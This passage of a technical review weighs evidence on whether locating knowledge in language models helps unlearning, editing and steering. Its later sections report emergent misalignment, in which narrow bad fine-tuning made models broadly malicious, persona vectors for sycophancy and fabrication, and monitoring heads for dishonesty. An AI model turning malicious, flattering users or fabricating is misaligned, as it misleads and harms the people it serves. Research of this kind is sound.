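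A high p-value doesn't prove that two locations are equally good, and each average in the main experiment came from only five runs. But the differences between oracle and random vectors were inconsistent and small, with average areas never more than 0.007 apart. The choice of loss mattered far more than the choice of location. Switching from DPO to NPO at the oracle location raised Llama's area from 0.492 to 0.619.

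All four losses depend on the model's answers or on activations in one layer, so perhaps they gave training too little guidance to exploit the right location. Lee and colleagues tried a more direct goal on Llama, training the chosen vectors to make the output of every MLP block match that of the model that had never seen the forget set. Random vectors achieved this about as well as the oracle vectors. This may be because the formula above sums the vectors' contributions, so if one vector adds something unwanted, training can change another that is active at the same time to subtract it.

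### LACUNA and its resurfacing test

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also planted knowledge in chosen weights, but concluded in favour of localization. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. At 1% or 2% per group, the models memorized too little of the personal data for the experiment to work.

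Three of the groups supplied people to forget and the other three supplied people to retain, so the forget set occupied 15% of the weights. (These percentages exclude the last two layers and a few other parts, which the masks did not cover.) Each kind of data (email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licences) had 100 people to forget and 100 to retain.

Boglioni and colleagues scored how well each unlearning method targeted the weights in the forget set's mask. The score measures how often a weight from the mask showed more sign of unlearning than one from outside it, judged by the size or direction of its change. A perfect score is 1, and random changes would score 0.5. They tested SimNPO, a variant of NPO that can change any weight, as well as MemFlex and AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT. They also built an oracle method, OracleGrad, which applies Gradient Difference to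 exactly the weights where the forget set was planted.

The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still recalled" is the percentage of tokens that the model still predicted correctly in the addresses it was meant to forget, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Method | Localization score, 1B | Still recalled, 1B | Still recalled, 7B | MMLU change, 1B | MMLU change, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
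| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 9.8 | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

OracleGrad's score of 0.915 only confirms that it changed the weights it was given, since it couldn't change any others. The low scores of the other methods aren't surprising either. Boglioni and colleagues had scattered the planted weights at random through the model, and a classifier they trained to find traces of the masked training did little better than guessing. Attribution methods might do better on knowledge that a model has stored through ordinary training.

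The more important evidence comes from a resurfacing test, which checks whether further training brings forgotten data back. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose data it had memorized. They then questioned it 200 times about each forgotten person and counted the people for whom it gave the right answer at least once. Many of the forgotten people's email addresses resurfaced after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

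This kind of resistance did not require precise localization, though. SimNPO, with localization scores of 0.512 to 0.516, resisted the test as well as OracleGrad did for phone numbers and driver's licences. After unlearning with MemFlex, which had a localization score of 0.500, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. SimNPO also lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, and a badly damaged model may leak less simply because it answers fewer questions correctly.

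### Why the two experiments disagree

OracleGrad differs from the other methods in more than location. It uses a different loss from SimNPO and changes 15% of the weights, while SimNPO may change all of them. Separating these effects would require running the same loss on a random mask of equal size, and neither the main paper nor its appendices include such a run. LACUNA therefore shows that a method limited to the right weights can work well, but not that choosing those weights was the reason it did. Boglioni and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues for a result about weights selected by localization techniques. The experiment with planted knowledge goes further because it doesn't depend on any such technique.

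However, Lee and colleagues didn't test whether forgotten answers came back after further training, and the location could matter for that even if it makes no difference to the trade-off. Suppose the planted weights add 5 to the model's score for a certain phone number. Unlearning at the oracle location could reduce the 5 to 0, while unlearning elsewhere could leave the 5 and add −5, which gives the same output. If later training shrinks the −5 to −3, the phone number's score rises to 2 in the second model but stays at 0 in the first, where the planted 5 is gone.

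Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found evidence that unlearning often leaves knowledge in the model's weights. They converted vectors of weights into the words those vectors make more likely, and looked for vectors whose words clearly belonged to a single concept. They used these to build ConceptVectors, a benchmark of hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and worked mainly by stopping the model from using them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder for an attacker to recover. This result supports locating knowledge before trying to remove it, but the benchmark includes only concepts that have such a vector, and many kinds of knowledge may not be stored so neatly.

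The masks also differ in size and granularity. Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in whole value vectors, 10% of which make up roughly 2% of Llama's weights. LACUNA's masks cover individual weights in both attention modules and MLP blocks, so nearly every neuron has some weights inside the forget set's mask and many outside it. A random mask of the same size would include weights from almost all the same neurons, so it could probably suppress the answers too.

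The oracle locations also differ in what else they store. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the model learned about the retained authors with all its weights, including the vectors that later received the forget set, so training only those vectors gave the retained information no special protection. In LACUNA, information about the retained people was stored in separate weights, which OracleGrad never changed. A random mask drawn from the whole model would include some of those weights, so the oracle could well have an advantage in retention there.

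Ordinary training doesn't sort facts into separate sets of weights, so Lee and colleagues' set-up is closer to a normal model in this respect. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in such models may not be very localized. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what a model memorizes to chosen weights during training, so its location would be known from the start.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

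Localization methods also differ in which stage of a computation they find. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that turn it into an answer. As in Meng and colleagues' account of recall, MLP blocks add the fact, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream, and later parts read it. Causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching, look for the parts with the largest effect on the output, so they can favour the later ones. If unlearning changes only those later parts, the sport is still in the residual stream, where other parts may be able to read it.

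To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and over layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They treated the MLP blocks in these layers as the lookup stage and fine-tuned only those. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this kind of probe, so for that dataset they first identified the parts of the model that act directly on the output, then searched for the MLP blocks that supply those parts with information.

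In one test, researchers made a model unlearn the sport of every basketball player in the dataset. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport, first when asked in the wording used for unlearning and then in a four-option multiple-choice question.

| Weights trained | Same wording (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
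| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 |

Unlearning limited to the weights that attribution patching located looked perfect in the original wording, but the model still chose the right sport in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. This is another case of overfitting to the test. Training the lookup layers produced unlearning that carried over to the multiple-choice format much better. Training all the weights came fairly close to that result, so most of the difference is between training badly chosen locations and the other approaches.

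The random parts are a poor control here, because training them hardly unlearned anything even when tested with the original wording. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and training all weights, but trained the random parts at the rate chosen for causal tracing. Training the random parts might have unlearned more at a rate tuned for them.

In another test, Guo and colleagues trained models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other located sites. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% for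 those edited at the lookup layers.

This relearning test is closer to LACUNA's than to anything in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and it shows that location can affect how easily knowledge returns. It gives less support for choosing the fact lookup layers in particular, because Guo and colleagues call the results of training all weights, all MLP blocks, random parts or random MLP blocks competitive with those of fact lookup. It shows most clearly that causal tracing chose a bad place to train, which fits the doubts Hase and colleagues raised about using it for editing. On CounterFact, relearning recovered no more than 7% of the forgotten answers for any method, so it couldn't distinguish the methods.

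### Choosing a few modules or many

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, compared located and random sites while varying how many they changed. Their method, LOCUS, is meant to remove dangerous capabilities, which they measured with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and patched activations between the two in both directions, one module at a time. A module scores highly if its harmless activation weakens the right answer to the hazardous question and its hazardous activation strengthens that answer in the harmless run.

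Within the high-scoring modules, LOCUS then multiplies each weight by its gradient and selects the weights with the largest products, typically the top 1%. Before training these weights, it suppresses directions in activation space that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, except where they overlap with directions used for other tasks.

In Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on general benchmarks. Training all the model's weights to reduce accuracy on the hazardous questions lowered the WMDP average to 39.8% and kept 87.4% of general performance. The two methods differ in several ways, so this comparison can't show how much locating the weights contributed.

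The random control is more informative. Das and Roy applied the same intervention to random sets of the same number of modules. When they changed a small or medium number, changing the located modules generally lowered WMDP accuracy much more than changing random ones. As the number grew, the gap shrank in several combinations of model and subject, because a larger random set is more likely to include modules that matter.

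This may also explain why Lee and colleagues saw no benefit. Their random 10% of value vectors included some from nearly every layer, whereas a random handful of whole modules can miss the relevant layers. Location would then matter much more when choosing a few large parts than when choosing many small ones.

But Das and Roy's random control measured only forgetting, so changing a located module might have lowered accuracy more because it did more damage in general. In a separate experiment, they tried four versions of LOCUS, and the one that replaced the located sites with non-specific ones had the worst balance of forgetting and retention. That supports localization, though they didn't run the recovery tests on random modules. Those tests compared LOCUS with other methods. The hazardous knowledge returned more slowly after LOCUS, but a good deal of it still came back.

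Das and Roy also report seemingly inconsistent figures for how concentrated the capabilities are. For Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of modules account for about 58% of the measured effect when they pool the three subjects, but at most 48.9% for any single subject. Adding or averaging the scores can't make the pooled share higher than the highest of the three. The same discrepancy appears for the other two models. Either they pooled the scores in some other way or some of the figures are wrong.

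### Saliency masks in image classifiers

Habbati and colleagues tested SalUn's masks in ResNet-18, an image classifier. They made it unlearn one class at a time, such as cats, by training it on random wrong labels for that class and correct labels for the others. They compared a saliency mask covering half the weights, a random mask of the same size, and no mask, keeping everything else the same.

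On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, all three versions stopped recognizing the forgotten class, but the class was still easy to recover from their activations. Habbati and colleagues averaged the activations for five images of the class, then checked whether the activations for other images of it were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. They were closer in 93.2% of cases with the saliency mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask. For a network retrained without the class, the figure was 41.5%.

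Lee and colleagues could say only that they had found no significant difference, but Habbati and colleagues tested for equivalence, using a margin of five percentage points set in advance. The differences between the three versions fell within that margin (p < 0.001). However, a random half of the weights includes about half of those that SalUn selects, which makes an effect of location harder to detect. Masks covering between 10% and 70% of the weights gave similar results on CIFAR-10, though for only three classes.

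The saliency masks depended little on the class they were meant to remove. Masks for two different classes shared 39.7% of their combined weights, and the forget-class mask shared 39.5% with a mask computed from the images the network should keep. By comparison, two random masks that each cover half the weights share a third on average.

Habbati and colleagues first suspected that the masks made no difference because 92% of the squared gradient was already in the later layers. To test this, they froze the last block and the final classifier and trained only the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so the network could stop recognizing the class without any change to the later layers.

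The choice between early and late layers did affect how the forgotten images were grouped. On CIFAR-100, the average of five images identified 59.0% of the others after training the early layers, compared with 25.5% for SalUn, about the same as for a retrained network. But the choice made little difference to a probe trained on the activations, which identified 92.2% of the forgotten images after training the early layers and 92.5% after SalUn. Much of that success must come from general visual features, because the probe also identified 87.4% in the retrained network, which had never seen the class. Still, neither location brought the figure down to that level. The loss rewarded only wrong labels, and training either end of the network could produce those without removing what the probe used.

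## Steering activations at a located site

Steering a model requires choosing a site, a direction in which to push the activations there, and a strength. A common approach is to find the site where a concept such as truthfulness is easiest to read from the activations, and push there.

### Reading a concept and pushing on it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. Training it takes labelled examples, such as true and false answers, and produces a vector of weights w and a number b for the formula

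$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the activation vector, p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in activation space. A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations for examples with the concept and subtract the average for examples without it. If the averages were (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 1) for false ones, this difference of means would be (2, 0).

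A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labeled data. It is a small network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the value of one feature, and each feature has its own direction. The network approximately rebuilds the original vector by adding these directions together, each in proportion to its feature's value. Researchers, or another language model, label a feature based on the texts that activate it most.

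To steer with any of these directions, a program adds a multiple of it to the activations, so that h becomes h + αw. Researchers usually find the strength α by trial. A feature can also be clamped, which means holding it at a fixed value whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, first record the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, then change the feature, rebuild the activation and add the missing part back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

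$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

where z_i is the feature's current value, α the value it is held at, and d_i its direction. Clamping therefore also adds a vector, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is. If its value is 3 and the clamp is 10, the program adds seven times the direction.

The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one for steering it. Suppose the first entry of an activation vector is the concept plus some unrelated quantity, and the second entry is the unrelated quantity alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But only the first entry changes when the concept appears, so steering along (1, −1) also lowers an entry that has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept would be (1, 0), provided the unrelated quantity has the same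 average in both cases.

### Detection and steering on the same layers

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how well various methods detect concepts and how well they steer. It used 500 concepts for each of four sites: two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The detection score is the AUROC, the chance that a random text containing the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

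For the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while the intervention pushed it to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
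|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small addition to the weight matrices. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, trains one direction for both detection and steering. Two other fine-tuning methods scored higher than LoRA, but neither scored as high as prompting.

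Probes detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but steered less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. So how well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. Location can't explain these differences, because the methods that steer with a direction all acted on the same layers. ReFT-r1 found a better change to make at those layers, and its steering score was more than twice that of the difference of means.

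Prompting has an advantage in this test because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is still the obvious alternative to steering for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. The test is only indirect evidence about repair, because getting a model to mention a bridge doesn't correct an error.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels had limited the autoencoders' performance. They matched features to the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With labels from several of the forums, clamping the features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. But AxBench tested LoRA on a different set of concepts, and prompting also did better with the new labels, so the new concepts may be easier. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature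 steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Truthfulness and the choice of heads

Inference-time intervention is an influential steering method that uses probes to choose its sites. It trains a probe on every attention head, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and changes their outputs by

$$o_h' = o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h$$

where o_h is the output of head h, u_h is the difference of means scaled to length one, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction.

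Wang and Veitch tested this method in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Their main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

With the standard method, the 16 heads with the best probes scored much higher than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the steering vectors. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its two averages may be close together, and the difference between them may be mostly noise. The random heads could therefore have failed because they were the wrong place to steer or because their vectors were bad.

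To separate these explanations, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location. They used IPO, a training method that makes truthful answers more likely relative to false ones, up to a limit. As a benchmark, they first used it to fine-tune the attention output matrices in every layer, which made the model almost perfectly truthful and informative. They then restricted the change to a chosen set of heads S in each layer:

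$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here r is the residual stream after the layer, o is the combined output of all the layer's heads, and W_h is the matrix that maps head h's output into the stream. Training finds the vectors a and b. The vector b_h replaces the difference of means, and a · o sets the steering strength separately for each token.

The optimized edit nearly matched this benchmark at the 16 located heads, and often at 16 random heads too. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Editing just one head matched the benchmark for five of the 24, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

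Editing one of those five heads proves only that truthfulness can be changed from that head, but someone who had tried just that one could have concluded that truthfulness is located there. To support that conclusion, they would have to show that comparable edits elsewhere fail. This matters in practice because monitoring a few heads for signs of dishonesty is of little use if changes at unrelated heads can make the model just as dishonest.

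The single-head edits were not entirely confined to one head. The formula limits which heads the edit writes through, but a · o reads every head in the layer, so an edit at one head could use information from the other 31. The located heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Of the 24 single heads, 19 did not match the benchmark, so some heads are probably better places to edit than others. Location mattered a great deal when the vector was a simple average, but much less when training could adapt the edit to its site. ROME also optimizes what it writes, and it worked at nearly every layer for much the same reason.

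### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct individual errors rather than change a broad trait like truthfulness. They gave two models 400 short clinical cases, 144 of which doctors had judged to contain a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%), although a linear probe on its layer 23 separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

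The other model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of 33,732 labelled concepts whose values a user can override. Basu and colleagues overrode the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they clamped 20 autoencoder features at layer 14. They also took the difference in mean activations between hazards Qwen had flagged and those it had missed, and added this difference at layer 22 or 23. They call the layer 22 version activation patching, although it adds a direction instead of copying an activation from another run.

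| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken | Random control (corrected; broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept override | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85; 29 of 47 |
| Clamped features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79; 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79; 7 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not run |

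Only the difference of means corrected more cases than it broke, and only at high strength. Even then, it left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. There was no random control at strength 10 because it would have exceeded the computing budget. At strength 5, the located direction had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction corrected three and broke nine. This suggests the direction mattered, even though it fixed few errors.

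The effects of the concept overrides look like noise. The best setting turned the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model less likely to flag hazards. After the random overrides, Steerling flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously flagged, so its earlier answer made little difference. Basu and colleagues seem to have generated these answers with random sampling. If so, just rerunning the model might have changed many of them.

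The result for clamped features is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. No ready-made one existed for this model, so Basu and colleagues trained their own on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, whereas well-trained autoencoders typically have between about 10 and 100. No case changed under any of the three conditions, including the random one. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the intervention, but it is also possible that the intervention barely altered the activations or never took effect.

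Keyword scoring causes a larger problem. The program counted "call your doctor" as flagging a hazard, but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so Qwen had flagged about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Some of the corrections may therefore have changed only the wording. Using the same scoring with and without steering doesn't rule this out. The counts also leave out the 256 harmless cases, so they don't show whether steering caused more false alarms.

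Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the probe's AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs. This gap means little because the two are different kinds of measure. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe reaches 96%, while the model's answers reach 70% under the original scoring. But the probe may have had an easier task. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognized which texts the doctors had written would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

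### Information that the model does not use

The probe in this experiment already had an AUROC of 0.96 at Qwen's first layer, before the model had done much processing, so the probe was probably detecting words in the message, such as the names of drugs or symptoms. A probe learns any pattern that correlates with its labels, whether or not the model has worked anything out from it.

In the faulty `mean` function, the first item of the list is in memory, and a programmer can print `values[0]`. But the loop never reads it, so changing it has no effect on the sum. Likewise, a probe shows that information is present at a site, but steering along the probe's direction only works if later parts of the model respond to that direction. In Qwen, the direction separating hazards from harmless cases was only partly aligned with the one separating flagged hazards from missed ones (cosine similarity 0.50,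 where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

Readable information can also be so widespread that it hardly narrows down the location. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) used probes on single heads to predict the gap between a model's correctness and its confidence, and it took 526 of the 960 heads to account for 80% of the total predictive signal. In *ChainSearch* (2026), which studies step-by-step reasoning on an artificial search task, heads chosen because their averages for the two groups were far apart had no consistent advantage over random heads. Reversing the steering direction didn't consistently improve or worsen the results either, so the directions may also have been of little use.

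### Choosing heads by their effect on the output

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS* (unrelated to the patch classifier of nearly the same name), got better results by choosing heads that affect what the model writes. They had models answer maths problems without showing working, then computed for each head the difference between its mean activations on right and wrong attempts. Steering the heads whose probes were most accurate lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B.

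COMPASS scores each head by

$$s_h = (W_U^{\top}\Delta p)\cdot(W_h\,\sigma_h u_h)$$

where Δp records how much more often each token begins a right answer than a wrong one, and W_U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. A head scores highly if pushing on it would directly favour the tokens that tend to begin right answers. Steering only the top-scoring heads raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 16 percentage points on average across three models. Heads chosen at random gave no reliable benefit.

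In one problem, Mary gets 1 kg of milk a day from each of 15 sheep and 2 kg from each of another 15. Without steering, Llama answered "15 kg". With steering, it began with "To find the total milk collected", worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 45. Right answers often began with "To", and wrong ones often began with a dollar sign, so much of the benefit may come from getting the model to start a derivation. Asking the model to reason step by step also does this, and was generally a little more accurate than steering, but used more tokens.

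*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also selects heads by their direct effect on the output, to change how models handle conflicting instructions. Steering a random half of all heads worked substantially worse in every setting, and the output collapsed about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads the method left out worked even worse, sometimes worse than not steering at all. Neither this experiment nor COMPASS's random control used edits optimized for each location, so they don't conflict with Wang and Veitch's result. But they do show that choosing heads by their effect can help a good deal when the edit is simple.

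### Features linked to emergent misalignment

Some of the strongest results for steering concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it malicious in general. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause using an autoencoder with 2.1 million features (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the bad training, then steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that changed behaviour most.

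The most effective feature, named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the badly trained versions. It had ranked only tenth by rise in activity, and another of the final ten had ranked 573rd. Ranking features by rise in activity produced a useful shortlist, but the researchers needed steering to find out which features on it mattered.

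*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended this work to four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical advice made Llama-3.1-8B give misaligned answers 22.92% of the time. Strengthening a single feature, related to the model's claims about its role as an assistant, reduced this to 1.67%. Steering a single feature also reduced the rate from 20.74% to 2.50% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.50% to 1.25% in Gemma 2 9B. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time.

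These are the best results from many features and steering strengths, and the test has only eight questions, with 30 answers to each. Luck is very unlikely to explain such large drops, but the drops may be smaller on other questions. The features also worked less reliably on models trained on subtly harmful security advice, and steering did not reduce the share of incoherent answers.

As a control for causing misalignment in healthy models, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each, all from the same pool of features whose activity had changed most. At their best strengths, random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for features selected by their descriptions. This is good evidence that the selection found features that can cause misalignment. The control didn't test repair, though, and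 a feature that causes misalignment can't always repair it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature that caused the most misalignment failed to suppress it reliably.

Wang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4o without using a located site. They fine-tuned a version that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar number of examples of good health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, but that model wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Since retraining takes so few examples, the toxic persona feature may be more useful as a warning than as a site for repair. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the researchers' tests still detected no misalignment.

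### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations for a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or a tendency to make things up. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for these two traits on three models. The original models' trait scores ranged from 4% to 34%, and subtracting the vector while a model ran brought every score below 6%. The answers stayed coherent except in Llama-3.1-8B with the vector for making things up, where coherence fell to 40%.

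Preventative steering adds the same vector while the model is fine-tuned on data that shows the trait, and stops adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. This worked only partly in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Fine-tuning without the vector gave trait scores of 89% to 100%. With the vector at its highest strength, scores ranged from 28% for sycophancy in Llama to 95% for making things up in the same model.

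The vector for making things up affected compliance with harmful requests much more than it affected the trait itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, the trait score was still 77% at the highest strength, but the share of harmful requests the model complied with on HarmBench, a safety test, fell from 72% to 4%. That drop is welcome, and it may partly reverse damage done by the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much more compliant. Preventing sycophancy in Llama raised compliance slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Tang and colleagues did not test random vectors, so the changes in compliance may not be specific to these vectors.

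## Why a location leaves the repair undetermined

Even a network small enough to work by hand can have several repairs for one correct location. This one takes a number x, computes a hidden activation h, and produces two outputs:

$$h = wx, \qquad y_1 = u_1 h, \qquad y_2 = u_2 h$$

Suppose a network computes h, the number of bottles in an order, from x, the number of boxes, and then uses h to compute the order's price and weight. Its parameters are w = 2 bottles per box, u₁ = 3 for the price of a bottle, and u₂ = 1 for a bottle's weight in kilograms. For one box, the network computes two bottles, a price of 6 and a weight of 2 kg, but the price should have been 3. For half a box, it computes h = 1 and a price of 3. Copying that h into the run for one box lowers the price to 3, so activation patching points to h.

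At least three repairs now pass the test that one box costs 3. An engineer could lower w to 1, lower u₁ to 1.5, or leave the weights unchanged and subtract 3 from the price.

| Version | Price, 1 box | Weight, 1 box | Price, 2 boxes | Weight, 2 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| w = 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| u₁ = 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Subtract 3 from y₁ | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

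Changing w also halves the parcel's weight, while changing u₁ affects only the price. Subtracting 3 gives the same results as changing u₁ when there is one box, but a different price when there are two.

Which repair is correct depends on the business. If a box holds only one bottle, w should be 1. If it holds two bottles at 1.5 each, u₁ is wrong. If every order gets a discount of 3, the subtraction is right. Choosing between them requires a specification that also covers the second output and other order sizes. The three repairs also change the price of half a box, which supplied the patched activation, to 1.5, 1.5 and 0 respectively. Nobody has said what half a box should cost, so these changes don't help us choose a repair.

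### The same change from different places

Even a complete specification of the outputs may not determine where to make the change. Setting w to 1 and u₂ to 2 gives every order the same price and weight as setting u₁ to 1.5 does.

Real models have alternatives of this kind too. Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked Qwen3-32B a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to the answer, Scar. Removing a group of 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much of such a group is necessary. The experiment used three smaller models and 12 neurons per question, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

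For each two-step question, Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, to the final one. Random neurons never had this effect. Changing the answer rarely took all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four, seven or eight, depending on the model.

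In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so each model may have further alternatives elsewhere. However, Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two answers and did not check them in text the model generated. Activations copied from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is disruption.

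*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found a similar ambiguity in networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several incompatible explanations of the same network met the usual criteria for a good explanation. Experiments on steering and unlearning fit this pattern, since random heads and value vectors worked as well as those chosen by localization.

If two separate groups of neurons can both correct an answer, an engineer has to choose between them by their effects on other inputs. Yavuz's groups had similar effects when the question was reworded but much weaker effects on other questions, so a group that corrects one answer may do little for related errors.

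### Carrying an error without causing it

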